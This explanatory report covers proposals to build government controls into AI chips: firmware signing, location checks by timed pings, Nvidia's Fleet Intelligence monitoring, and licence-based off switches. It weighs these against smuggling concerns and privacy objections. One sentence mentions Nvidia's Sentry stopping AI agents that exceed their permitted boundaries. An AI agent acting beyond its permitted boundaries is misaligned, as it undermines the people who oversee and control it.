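# Kill-switch and backdoor fears over government-controlled AI chip features

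## Who can change an AI chip after it is sold

AI chips are the processors, mostly data-centre GPUs, used to train and run AI models. The American company Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones. Governments, especially the US government, have proposed building controls into these chips. Some controls would report which country a chip is in, and others would stop a chip from running unless its owner held a current permission. Buyers abroad, foreign regulators and chipmakers fear that such controls would let the US government disable the chips or watch or coerce their owners, and that criminals or rival states could take over the controls.

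Any foreign buyer therefore has to ask who else can affect a chip once it is running in the buyer's data centre. Nvidia's current chips accept low-level software only from Nvidia, and the owner ordinarily has to install it. The server around the chip provides other means of access, and companies other than Nvidia write the software for some of them.

### Export controls and smuggling

The proposals grew out of US export controls and the smuggling that evades them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law-firm summary, traces how the Commerce Department has, since October 2022, repeatedly widened its limits on supplying advanced chips to companies headquartered in China. The newest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia,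 Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because chips might be sent on from there. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI, a research group, totalled the allegations of diverted or missing chips through the end of 2025 and found that they amounted to the computing power of almost 300,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia GPU. Neither figure counts confirmed cases. Inspections have not settled the matter because boxes and labels are easy to fake. In a case against people linked to the server maker Super Micro, prosecutors allege that inspectors saw dummy servers after the real ones had left for China, and that a broker and others used a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers on the eve of a government visit, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged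 Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). A superseding indictment added another defendant in December, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). A chip that could reliably report its own location would be harder to fake than a sticker, and O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, argue that it would give honest owners a cheap way to prove that they still have their chips.

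### The layers of an AI server

Nvidia publishes overviews of its security design but few specifications. Its white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), covers the company's two recent generations of data-centre GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest outside account. Its team, from IBM and Ohio State University, intercepted the traffic between Nvidia's driver and an H100 to infer what the closed parts of the chip do. The table draws on these two accounts and on manuals from Nvidia and other companies.

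| Layer | Who writes or makes it | Who signs it | How it changes after sale | Does it need a network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | Nvidia designs it; a contract manufacturer makes it | Nvidia certifies an identity key inside each chip | It does not change | No |
| Chip firmware | Nvidia | Nvidia | The owner installs a package or a new driver | Only to fetch the file |
| Driver | Nvidia | Varies; the operating system can check the signature | The owner installs a new version | Only to fetch the file |
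| Management controller | The server maker or its supplier | Usually the server or board maker | The owner installs a package | It has its own network port, which the owner can isolate |
| Monitoring software | Nvidia, other vendors or the owner | The chip does not check it | The owner installs or removes it | Yes, if it reports to an outside service |
| Cloud services | Nvidia, for its own services | Nvidia signs the reference data | Nvidia changes them on its own servers | Yes |

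The silicon limits what firmware and software can do. During manufacture, each GPU receives a unique secret key in microscopic fuses, and nobody can rewrite that key later. The chip also contains a small start-up program in read-only memory. Nvidia cannot add a circuit to a chip it has already shipped, so any special hardware that a control needs must be in the chip when it is sold. Firmware can still put existing circuits to new uses.

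Firmware is the low-level software that starts a device and controls its hardware. Much of the GPU's firmware comes bundled with the driver, the program through which the operating system communicates with the GPU. Nvidia supplies this firmware as files that a processor inside the GPU uses for start-up and management tasks, so an owner who updates the driver may also be replacing code that runs on the chip. Part of the driver is open source, and Nvidia supports only the open version of that part for its Blackwell generation and later. An owner or auditor can read the code that sends commands to the chip, but the firmware that carries them out is closed, as are the software libraries through which AI programs use the GPU.

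A server also contains many parts besides GPUs. Nvidia's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* lists separate firmware for power supplies, storage drives, internal switches and network cards, including one from Intel. On the same system, Nvidia holds the top key for the firmware that starts the operating system. A 2026 release of that firmware added a Microsoft key that Nvidia had signed, according to the guide.

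The management controller is the layer that most resembles a remote control. It is a small separate computer on the server's motherboard, and according to the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2023), it works independently of the operating system, even when the server is shut down. A technician can use it to see the screen, cut the power, replace firmware, and read the GPUs' temperature and inventory. Nertney and Mandakolathur call this channel "extremely powerful" and warn of catastrophic effects if the wrong person gains access to it. The NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, describes the controller's firmware as "highly privileged".

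Companies other than Nvidia may write that firmware. Dell servers have Dell's own management controller, which customers use to install Nvidia's GPU firmware. Other server makers, including HPE and ASUS, have used software from a supplier called AMI. Daily Security Review's *CISA Confirms Active Exploitation of Critical AMI MegaRAC BMC Vulnerability* reported that attackers exploited a flaw in AMI's software that let them bypass the login and take full control of a server. A buyer who worries only about the GPU's designer overlooks the supplier of the management controller's firmware, who has more direct access to the power supply.

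Monitoring software collects telemetry, data that a device reports about itself, such as its temperature, power use, identity and software version. Operators of data centres with thousands of GPUs practically need it to find failing parts. The owner can keep the data in the building or send it outside. Nvidia's service, Fleet Intelligence, sends telemetry to Nvidia's cloud through a program that customers choose to install. Nvidia says the program cannot change a GPU's settings.

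Cloud services matter most to customers who use confidential computing, an optional mode that shields their data from whoever operates the server. Before work starts in this mode, software in the customer's virtual machine checks that the GPU is genuine and unaltered, a step called attestation. The GPU signs a report on its firmware with a key derived from its burned-in identity. The customer's software then contacts Nvidia's servers to check whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates that authenticate the chip, and then to fetch the measurements that genuine firmware should produce. In the sequence Nertney and Mandakolathur describe, programs run on the GPU only after this check succeeds. Nvidia could therefore make a chip fail the check by revoking a certificate, which would block confidential work for customers who abide by the result. The chip could still do ordinary work, which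 does not depend on the check.

### How signed firmware gives the maker power

Modern GPUs accept firmware only if it carries a valid signature from the maker. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* sets out the sequence for Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, which in outline runs as follows:

1. Nvidia computes a hash of the firmware file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. It signs the file with its signing key, a secret number that only Nvidia should have.
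2. The owner puts the file on the server. When the GPU receives power, a small security processor inside it starts from the read-only program, before any other firmware can run.
3. The driver tells this processor where the firmware is in memory and passes along the hash, the signature and a public key for checking them.
4. The processor checks the signature. If it is valid, the first piece of firmware starts, then checks and starts the main management firmware. If it is not, the firmware does not run.

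The signature check protects owners from intruders. Someone who breaks into a server cannot install modified firmware on the GPU unless they have also stolen Nvidia's signing key. But the check also prevents owners from editing the firmware themselves or hiring a local company to replace it, and they cannot use the chip without firmware. A valid signature proves only that the firmware was signed with Nvidia's key, so a version that ran the chip at half speed would pass the check if Nvidia signed it.

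The update procedure that Nvidia documents gives the company no way to deliver such a version by itself. According to Nvidia's *About Firmware Updates*, the owner downloads a package from a support website, installs it through the management controller or the operating system, and restarts the machine. For some components, the owner has to unplug and reconnect every power supply. Installing through the controller requires its network address, a user name and a password, all of which belong to the owner. The owner of a data centre with no internet connection could carry the file in on a disk, or never update.

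Much of the maker's practical influence comes from updates, because an owner who never updates goes without fixes for security holes and faults. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, for example, advises some users to avoid a firmware version that could make a GPU lose its connection to the server during start-up. According to the same page, Nvidia does not support going back to version 1.7.1 or earlier for customers who use its confidential modes and have moved to 1.8.0 or later. Makers have a good reason to block downgrades, since old versions contain holes that attackers know about. But this means that a wary buyer can be unable to reverse an update after accepting it, and the buyer cannot read the update's code.

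Some of a chip's behaviour can change without new firmware. The security processor gives access to stored settings, which the Linux kernel documentation calls "knobs". They include error correction, confidential mode and the configuration of the fast links between GPUs. The documentation's examples are all ordinary operating options, and none is a remote off switch, but they show that a chip can ship with a function that someone can later turn on by changing a stored value.

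### Kill switches, backdoors and the four feared powers

A kill switch lets someone other than the owner stop a device from working. A backdoor is a hidden or reserved way into a device that bypasses its normal access controls. People who argue about AI chips often use the terms interchangeably, but a device can have one without the other. A secret login that only copies files, for example, is a backdoor but not a kill switch, and a kill switch can be fully disclosed in the sales contract. Nvidia denies that its chips contain either. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* uses a narrower description, referring to controls that "can remotely disable GPUs without user knowledge and consent". That wording might not cover a shut-off that the buyer had agreed to, although the company also objects to any hardwired switch beyond the user's control.

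A chip's control functions differ in whether the owner knows about them and who operates them. The power control in the management controller is disclosed, and the owner has the password. Nvidia's exclusive right to sign firmware is also disclosed, but the owner has no control over it. A permission system that a government imposed by law would also be public but outside the owner's control. A hidden function under outside control is the hardest for a buyer to rule out. Gu and colleagues had this difficulty when they scanned the 16-megabyte region through which a server reads an H100's control registers, the small memory cells that hold its settings and status. With confidential mode on, 1,042 locations still returned non-zero values, and no public document explains what each one does. This is not evidence of a backdoor, since data-centre staff need some registers to manage the card. But the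 team could not tell from outside which registers were necessary, and asked Nvidia to explain them.

The fears themselves concern four different powers, which need different amounts of access.

Locating a chip is easiest, because each GPU has a unique identity and any message that it or its server sends over the internet carries a network address, which roughly indicates where it is. Owners can prevent this today by running the machine offline. Location verification, which checks what country or area a chip is in, would be useful for export control only if owners could not secretly opt out or falsify the result. O'Gara and colleagues, who favour research into such checks, acknowledge that governments could use badly designed ones for surveillance.

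Anyone who has the management controller's password can already disable or slow a chip, because they can cut the power. Confidential mode does not prevent this, and Nertney and Mandakolathur list denial of service among the threats it does not cover. Nvidia could also sign firmware that limits performance, but the owner would have to install it. An operating licence would be a signed, time-limited permission without which the chip would refuse to run or would run slowly. It would remove the safeguard of needing the owner to install something, because the outside party could stop or slow the chip by declining to issue the next licence.

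Confidential mode helps keep data from being read, mainly by the company that runs the server. It encrypts what travels between the main processor and the GPU, and it limits what the management controller can see of the GPU to basic health information. Users must still trust Nvidia, because a GPU has to hold data in readable form while computing on it, and Nvidia's firmware runs inside the protected area. Firmware that copied data would still need a way to send it out of the building, and the owner controls the firewall. Gu and colleagues found smaller leaks, because the driver's commands to the chip were encrypted but most of the surrounding information about them was not. They could not assess the path that ordinary AI programs use, because the software is closed.

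The last power is to threaten any of these things in order to get something else. A threat can work without being carried out, and a threat to use a kill switch can work even if the switch does not exist, as long as the chip's owner cannot be sure of that. A government can also make threats that do not rely on a chip feature. Under the November 2026 rule, a foreign data centre that was already supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies must obtain a US licence within 90 days to continue, or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster regards some of the rule's claims about such existing arrangements as legally contestable. But an operator that depends on American chips for its next expansion has reason to comply anyway, even though its installed GPUs will run as before whatever it decides.

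## Checking a chip's location and what that reveals

An owner can disguise a server's internet address by routing traffic through another country. Satellite positioning is more precise but no harder to fake. Equipment costing about $200 can forge a GPS signal, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. GPS signals also often fail to get through data-centre walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out. Most proposals for AI chips therefore use delay-based, or ping-based, location verification, in which a trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the answer takes. This method is imprecise, locating a chip to within about 10 to 1,000 km by IAPS's estimate, but an owner cannot make the signal travel faster than light.

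### How a timed reply limits distance

The trusted server, called a landmark, has to be in a known place, and the chip has to hold a secret key that nobody else has. The check then runs as follows:

1. The landmark sends the chip a challenge, usually a fresh random number, and starts timing.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the result back. Because the number is new each time, the owner cannot replay an old answer.
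3. The landmark stops timing and checks the signature, which shows which chip replied.
4. The landmark converts the elapsed time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The conversion is simple arithmetic:

maximum distance = signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because the signal travels to the chip and back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. If the reply arrives after 12 ms and the chip spent 2 ms of that on signing, the chip is at most 200 × (12 − 2) ÷ 2 = 1,000 km from the landmark. It is probably much closer, because cables do not run in straight lines and every router adds delay.

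The distance limit depends on the assumed signing time and signal speed. If the chip took only 1 ms to sign, the correct limit is 1,100 km, so a cautious verifier subtracts only the shortest time the chip could need. The speed of 200 km per millisecond is a limit for ordinary glass fibre only. Radio signals travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond, which would raise the limit for the same 12 ms reply to 1,500 km.

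A circle with a radius of 1,000 km covers several countries in most parts of the world. Using more than one landmark narrows down the chip's location, because the chip must lie where all the circles overlap. An unsigned outline that builds on the IAPS report and shares its title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests that each landmark send about 20 pings and keep the fastest, to filter out temporary congestion. The landmarks would also ping each other to learn how delay relates to distance on real routes, and draw a curve that about 95% of those measurements fall under. The curve gives a tighter estimate than the physical limit but no guarantee, because about 5% of the measurements lie beyond it.

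*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested the overlapping-circles method on a cloud GPU. The timings were consistent with the GPU's true site and ruled out nine of 11 false sites around the world. An owner could have claimed either of the other two without contradicting the measurements. One of the 169 servers that responded was registered at the wrong location, and the calculation had to discard it.

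A fast reply is much better evidence of a chip's location than a slow one. Suppose that a chip licensed for Singapore is actually in Hong Kong, about 2,600 km away. Over fibre, its replies cannot reach a Singapore landmark in less than 26 ms. The smuggler can only add to that delay, so a reply within 5 ms would clear the owner. A reply after 30 ms might come from Hong Kong or from a Singapore data centre with a congested connection. No reply might mean that the owner runs the machine offline or that a firewall is blocking the ping, as firewalls normally do. The unsigned outline therefore recommends comparing measurements over hours or days before anyone opens an investigation.

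Well-funded smugglers could also lease dark fibre, unused cable that avoids the congestion of the public internet. Traffic on it would travel faster than the calibrated estimate assumes, though not faster than the physical limit. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, add that an attacker who takes control of a landmark can falsify the timings, and that the method cannot locate chips in a shipping crate or warehouse.

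The check also depends on the key staying secret. A GPU normally has no internet connection of its own, so the server's main processor relays its messages. If the processor does nothing but relay them, moving the GPU to another country lengthens the delay and reveals the move. But someone who copied the key out of the chip could use the copy in Singapore to send fast, valid replies while running the chip elsewhere. Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by its hardware characteristics instead of a stored key in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. Their method re-identified up to 100% of GPUs in small-scale tests.

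### Accuracy and the H100 demonstrations

Avellar and Grunewald write that developers have built a working but "rudimentary" prototype for Nvidia's H100, and they give no accuracy figure for it. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* and Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, also report H100 demonstrations. The prototype is good evidence that an existing chip can answer a timed challenge without new hardware, but weak evidence about how the method would perform across thousands of sites. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmark network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is small for a company of Nvidia's size.

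Nvidia seems to agree that the method is feasible. Representative Bill Foster is a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips. He told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia staff had said in technical discussions that they could do it. The staff never put this in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). In public, a trade association that Nvidia belongs to had called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible".

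Location checks are accurate to within about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), as reported in a Tech Times article cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, gives a median error of about 60 miles (97 km). The figures are compatible because the first is a best case and the second is typical. The 60-mile figure also matches the research behind the unsigned outline, which found a median error under 100 km using 80 landmarks in Europe.

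That would be enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not to tell Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, across a narrow strait, or to distinguish two data centres in the same city. The hardest cases are places near a restricted country, such as Taiwan, where the outline calls for especially dense landmarks. The outline's supporting measurements come from Europe and the United States, whereas much of the concern about smuggling involves Southeast Asia. According to the outline, accuracy in the permitted countries still needs testing.

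CSET nevertheless prefers timing checks to most of the alternatives. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise explains that the team judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only timing checks and physical inspections passed. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks did. Feldgoise still calls the limitations of timing checks serious and recommends inspections to follow up on suspicious results.

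### What Fleet Intelligence does

Nvidia offers location checks as part of Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service. The owner installs a program, called the agent, on each server. According to Nvidia's post on the service's general release, the agent collects data about the server, its GPUs, the links between them and the network. This data includes power use, temperature, errors and how busy each GPU is, and the service also checks driver and firmware versions. The agent streams all this to Nvidia's cloud, where the customer can view it on a dashboard. Nvidia also gathers what it describes as anonymous data on faults across all its customers to predict failures.

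The service includes an integrity check that runs daily or on demand. Like confidential computing, the check relies on attestation, but here Nvidia's own servers compare the GPU's signed report with genuine firmware and return a pass or a fail.

Nvidia describes the agent as read-only and has published its source code. Customers can save sample output locally to see what the agent would send. The public code does not cover the Nvidia servers that receive the data.

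Nvidia's post mentions location only as a way of grouping machines on the dashboard and does not describe measuring it. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service combines server telemetry with communication delays, and TechRound, relaying Reuters, describes timing checks between customers' machines and Nvidia's servers. If these reports are right, Nvidia owns both the landmark servers and the signing keys, and a foreign buyer has to trust the company on both.

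The service monitors three generations of chips, Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but runs integrity checks only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. This is a significant gap for catching smugglers, because the H100 is a Hopper chip. Without a signed response from the GPU, Nvidia has to rely on reports from the software agent on the owner's server, which a dishonest owner could replace with an altered copy. According to TechRound, Nvidia was considering options for Hopper and the older Ampere generation when the first reports about the service appeared.

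### From optional to required

Nvidia announced the service in December 2025 as "opt-in" and "customer-installed". It presented the software as a way to keep GPUs running well and did not mention smuggling in the announcement. Tom's Hardware noted at the time that Nvidia had not formally confirmed that the software could locate a chip. Nvidia made the service generally available in May 2026, and it was free and still voluntary.

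Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that Nvidia then began requiring cloud companies in the region to join the monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. A company could still refuse, but it would lose its partner status.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia went further and said it would require Fleet Intelligence for all neoclouds outside the United States. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Nvidia's stated aim was "to help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia now described the service as a secure tool for verifying the location and identity of products for US export compliance, and said it would keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

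The announcement came three days before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify to a Senate committee about China's access to the company's chips. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia gave no start date, did not list the chip models covered and did not say what happens to an operator that declines. Nvidia said customers could use the tool to verify their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, but did not say whether BIS would receive data at other times. The company also said the service already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but without a total for comparison, the share of the installed base it monitors is unclear.

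The agent may still be read-only, as it was in May. But customers who doubted it could previously choose not to install it, and neoclouds outside the United States may no longer have that choice if they want to keep buying from Nvidia.

### What the data says about the owner

A timing check and a monitoring service reveal very different amounts of information. The table shows what someone could infer from each kind of data. The US government column assumes the government gets the data from Nvidia or the customer, and the last column assumes a thief has broken into an account or server that holds it.

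| Data | What Nvidia could infer | What the US government could infer | What a thief could infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip identity and rough location | Whether a chip has left the country it was sold to | Where to send inspectors, and which reseller to question | Which region a chip is in |
| Number of GPUs at each site | The customer's total capacity | Whether a site could train a large AI model | Which sites hold the most valuable hardware |
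| Power use and activity over time | When the customer may need more chips | When a large training run may be under way | Whether a company is short of business |
| Driver and firmware versions | Which customers have not updated | Which known security holes its intelligence agencies could use | Which known security holes are still open |
| Errors and temperatures | Which parts are about to fail | How reliably the site runs | When the site is under strain |

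A timing check on its own reveals only the information in the first row. Repeating it across many chips would also begin to reveal the second. IAPS lists this as a possible use of location verification, suggesting that regulators could spot large clusters in a region and roughly guess the size of the model being trained. The information in the remaining rows comes from telemetry, which a location check does not need.

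Nvidia says that the agent collects only data about the machine and its state, which would exclude the models, prompts and training data that customers most want to protect. But activity data can still be commercially sensitive. For example, a neocloud's GPUs may sit idle because it has lost a customer. Nvidia, which also sells chips to the neocloud's competitors, could see the drop in activity before the neocloud's investors did. If one tenant rents a whole cluster, the activity data is mostly a record of that tenant's work, even though the tenant did not install the agent. *Nvidia will KI-Cloud-Anbieter außerhalb der USA zur Standortprüfung seiner Chips verpflichten* (Seyfferth, 2026) therefore covers what tenants, as well as operators, should clarify.

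### Objections and replies

The privacy objection on record comes from unnamed critics cited in AI Frontiers, who compare location checks to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government proposal for a mandated backdoor into encrypted communications. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a technology policy think tank, replied there that a timing check would reveal "nothing about what's going on inside the chip", nor the chip's exact position. He is right about timing checks. The Clipper chip would have given the government access to what people said, whereas a signed reply to a random number contains nothing about the owner's work. But his reply, made in May 2025, does not apply to Fleet Intelligence, which also sends activity data. Supporters also point out that consumer devices such as iPhones already have location features. AI Frontiers adds that a stolen iPhone can be disabled remotely,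 which is unlikely to reassure a buyer who fears a kill switch.

Designers could reduce what a timing check reveals. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a device that contacts the landmark, possibly without identifying itself, and works out its own position. It could then issue a signed statement that it is in an allowed area and keep the measurement private. If the landmark does the measuring instead, the device could delay its answers so that they only just confirm it is in the right region. Either design would let an export-control agency confirm that a chip is in an allowed country while learning very little else.

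Other critics doubt that location is worth collecting. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that a GPU in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China, and its location would be the same in both cases. The CSET findings include the same limitation. The criticism is fair, and it also gives owners a reason to worry about privacy, because an agency that wants to know who is using a chip will have to ask for more than its location.

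The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that mandatory location features would add weaknesses for attackers to exploit. The size of that risk depends on the design. A timing check requires the owner to let some outside traffic through the firewall, but the code that answers it can be short and do nothing else. Fleet Intelligence opens a continuous channel out of the data centre and gathers many customers' data in one place. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify location. It objects to the government mandate, which it expects to make American technology look government-controlled.

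Operators have been more concerned with delays. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American Nvidia partner with a hub in Malaysia. He told Martin that the new US licensing rules were "another hurdle" for honest customers who had already passed background checks, and risked "vilifying an entire region". He said Fleet Intelligence was welcome if it helped those customers get approval. This is the view of one American reseller, so it is weak evidence of how foreign operators feel about reporting to Nvidia.

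The more serious worry is that a government might later restrict chips that fail a location check. IAPS wrote that the mechanisms it studied would not permit "invasive, unilateral monitoring", because owners would use them to make claims about their own chips. But the same report lists "region locking", in which a chip would stop working if nobody could verify its location, among the actions open to regulators. The unsigned outline also suggests slowing or deactivating chips after failed checks, once testing has shown the system to be accurate and secure. Under such a rule, a congested connection or a misconfigured firewall could shut down an owner's chips even if the owner had never moved them.

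## How a chip could be switched off from afar

A rule that deactivates chips after a failed location check needs a mechanism inside the chip to carry it out. Researchers have proposed several, and Chinese state media have described others. The designs differ most in what happens when no message reaches the chip. A chip that shuts down on command keeps working, while one that needs a licence eventually stops.

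| Design | What someone sends | What the chip checks | What happens if the check fails or nothing arrives | Does it need a connection? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown command | A signed order to stop | The signature, the chip's identity and whether the order is new | The chip keeps running | Yes | No detailed public design for AI chips |
| Start-up check | Firmware and, in proposed versions, a permission | The signature and version, and the permission | The chip does not start | No | Firmware check in use; permission check proposed |
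| Expiring licence | A signed allowance for one chip | The signature, the chip's identity and the licence number | The chip stops or slows when its allowance runs out | No, files can travel on a disk | Proposed for AI chips; Intel sells licences for some processor features |
| Embedded security blocks | Random numbers out, signed licences back | Each block checks a licence for its own number | The blocks halt and the chip cannot compute correctly | No live link, but messages must travel both ways | Proposed |
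| Throttling | A signed order, or a signal from a detector on the chip | The signature on an outside order | The chip keeps running at full speed | Only for an outside order | Simulated |

### Shutdown commands and start-up checks

The simplest off switch is a message that orders a chip to stop. The message would have to name the chip and carry the issuer's signature, along with a number or date to show that it was not an old order sent again. A forged order would have no effect, and an owner could block a genuine one by keeping the data centre offline. Petrie (2025) rejects commands in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a shielded, offline chip in an unknown place.

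Two recent measures described as kill switches act on AI software rather than chips. Nvidia's Sentry, announced in September 2026, runs on a separate processor and can stop an AI agent within milliseconds if it exceeds its permitted boundaries, according to Lacsina, in *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*. It does not shut down the GPU. James (2026), in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, describes a bill that would let the US Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down their AI models. Such orders would require no chip feature.

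A start-up check can disable a chip without receiving a message at that moment. Nvidia's GPUs already have such a check and do not run firmware without a valid signature. O'Gara and colleagues call this an extreme form of throttling. The existing check tests only whether the firmware is genuine, but a designer could add other conditions. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes a security module that would block a chip if its firmware was out of date or if it lacked an up-to-date operating licence where the rules required one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes firmware that would deactivate or limit a chip in an unauthorised area. Representative Foster has planned a bill to keep improperly licensed chips from starting.

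An owner who distrusts a chip update can decline it today and live with the unfixed security holes. With the CNAS module, users would have "no choice but to update", in the report's words, so an owner would have to accept any change the maker made to the chip's behaviour or lose the use of the chip. CNAS presents this as a benefit because every chip would get security fixes. It also says the module needs no secret monitoring or insecure backdoor. That may be true, but a buyer who fears a kill switch could object to the module even if its workings were completely public.

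If a GPU checks for permission only at start-up, a government that withdraws permission cannot choose when the GPU stops. A GPU that is already running continues until someone restarts it, which might be weeks later, when the server needs a repair or an update, so a data centre would lose its chips at irregular intervals. Most of the detailed proposals therefore also limit how long a chip can run after it has started.

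### Licences that run out

Any licensing system has three parts, according to O'Gara and colleagues: a licence, a meter that measures use, and a throttling action that stops or slows the chip. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, gives a detailed design that could run on existing chips. It works as follows:

1. The owner sends the chip's identity number to a regulator and gets back a small signed file, the licence. It names the chip and contains a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work.
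2. When the chip starts, it checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware. It also checks that the licence names this chip and has a higher number than any licence the chip has already used.
3. If the licence passes, the chip records the number, adds the allowance to its meter and works normally.
4. The meter counts down with every clock cycle. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it displays an error and does no more computing.

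The example licence in the paper allows 10^15 cycles, which is a little over eight days at 1.41 GHz, the clock speed of Nvidia's older A100 GPU. Because the licence counts cycles, the designer doesn't have to build in a clock that the owner cannot reset. For a GPU that runs day and night, as most in data centres do, a cycle allowance has nearly the same effect as an expiry date. *Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes putting both in the licence and adding a ceiling in the hardware that no licence could exceed.

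The chip checks its licence without contacting anyone, so researchers call the method offline licensing. For isolated data centres, Petrie suggests that owners apply by email or through a website. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that someone could deliver renewals physically. The regulator would then have no live access to the data centre but would still decide how long it could operate.

A chip need not stop completely when its licence expires. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a version from RAND, a research organisation, in which an unlicensed GPU would fall to 1% of its normal performance. An engineer could still log in and run tests, but a job that normally takes a day would take more than three months.

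The firmware design also has practical drawbacks for honest owners. A chip loses the rest of its current licence when its power is cut, so a site that restarts often would use up its licences faster. The chip may also have little permanent memory for recording used licences. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each licence took one bit, five years of monthly licences would need 60 bits, and five years of daily licences would need more than 1,800.

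The design might also work on existing GPUs. Petrie concludes from Nvidia's public documentation that the H100 already has the most important security features the design needs. He estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six. Owners of chips already sold would have to install the new firmware. Petrie suggests requiring this by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment when they next apply to buy chips. A foreign owner could refuse and keep its existing GPUs running, but might not be able to buy more.

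Two years after that estimate, Ansari still classed hardware-enforced licensing as "requires R&D", meaning it was plausible but had no working prototype. This may be because nobody ordered one, since the engineering was estimated to take only months. Even so, nobody has shown how licensing would behave across a large installation, and O'Gara and colleagues list checking licences on hundreds of thousands of chips as an open research question.

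Commercial precedents show that parts of the idea work. Intel On Demand customers must buy licences to unlock certain processor functions. Without a licence, the processor lacks only those functions, whereas an AI chip would be almost useless. In 2021, Nvidia restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards. Petrie expects licensing to be simpler than that restriction, since the chip would not have to detect what kind of job it was running.

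### Off switches spread through the chip

Firmware licensing depends on a few security features, and a determined owner with physical access might defeat them. The 2025 proposal for embedded off-switches would instead spread thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each block would control a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data, and would disable it without a current licence. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would need fewer than 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

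A block generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The chip collects the nonces and the owner passes them to the authoriser, which might be a national regulator or a group of countries. The authoriser signs a licence for each nonce and sends it back. The block checks the signature and adds to its usage allowance, which falls by one with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the logic it controls. Since the parts of the chip depend on one another, the whole computation then goes wrong.

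Every security block's allowance starts at zero when the chip receives power, which is the most troublesome detail for an honest owner. With the firmware design, an owner could keep spare licences on the chip for the next restart, but security blocks make this impossible because a licence is valid only for a nonce that does not exist until the chip requests a licence. After a power cut, a whole data centre would have to wait for the authoriser's reply. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, to allow time to repair a broken connection or carry the data by hand. That would protect a site that lost only its connection, but not one that also lost power.

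Isolated data centres would also have to let information out. Petrie puts the nonces at about 10 kB and acknowledges that owners may worry about leaks. Although the file is small, a security team inspecting it could not tell random numbers from encrypted secrets. Owners might more easily accept one of his alternative block designs, which builds each nonce from a fixed block number and a counter, because they could predict what the file should contain. His own reason for proposing it is that random-number generators are hard to verify.

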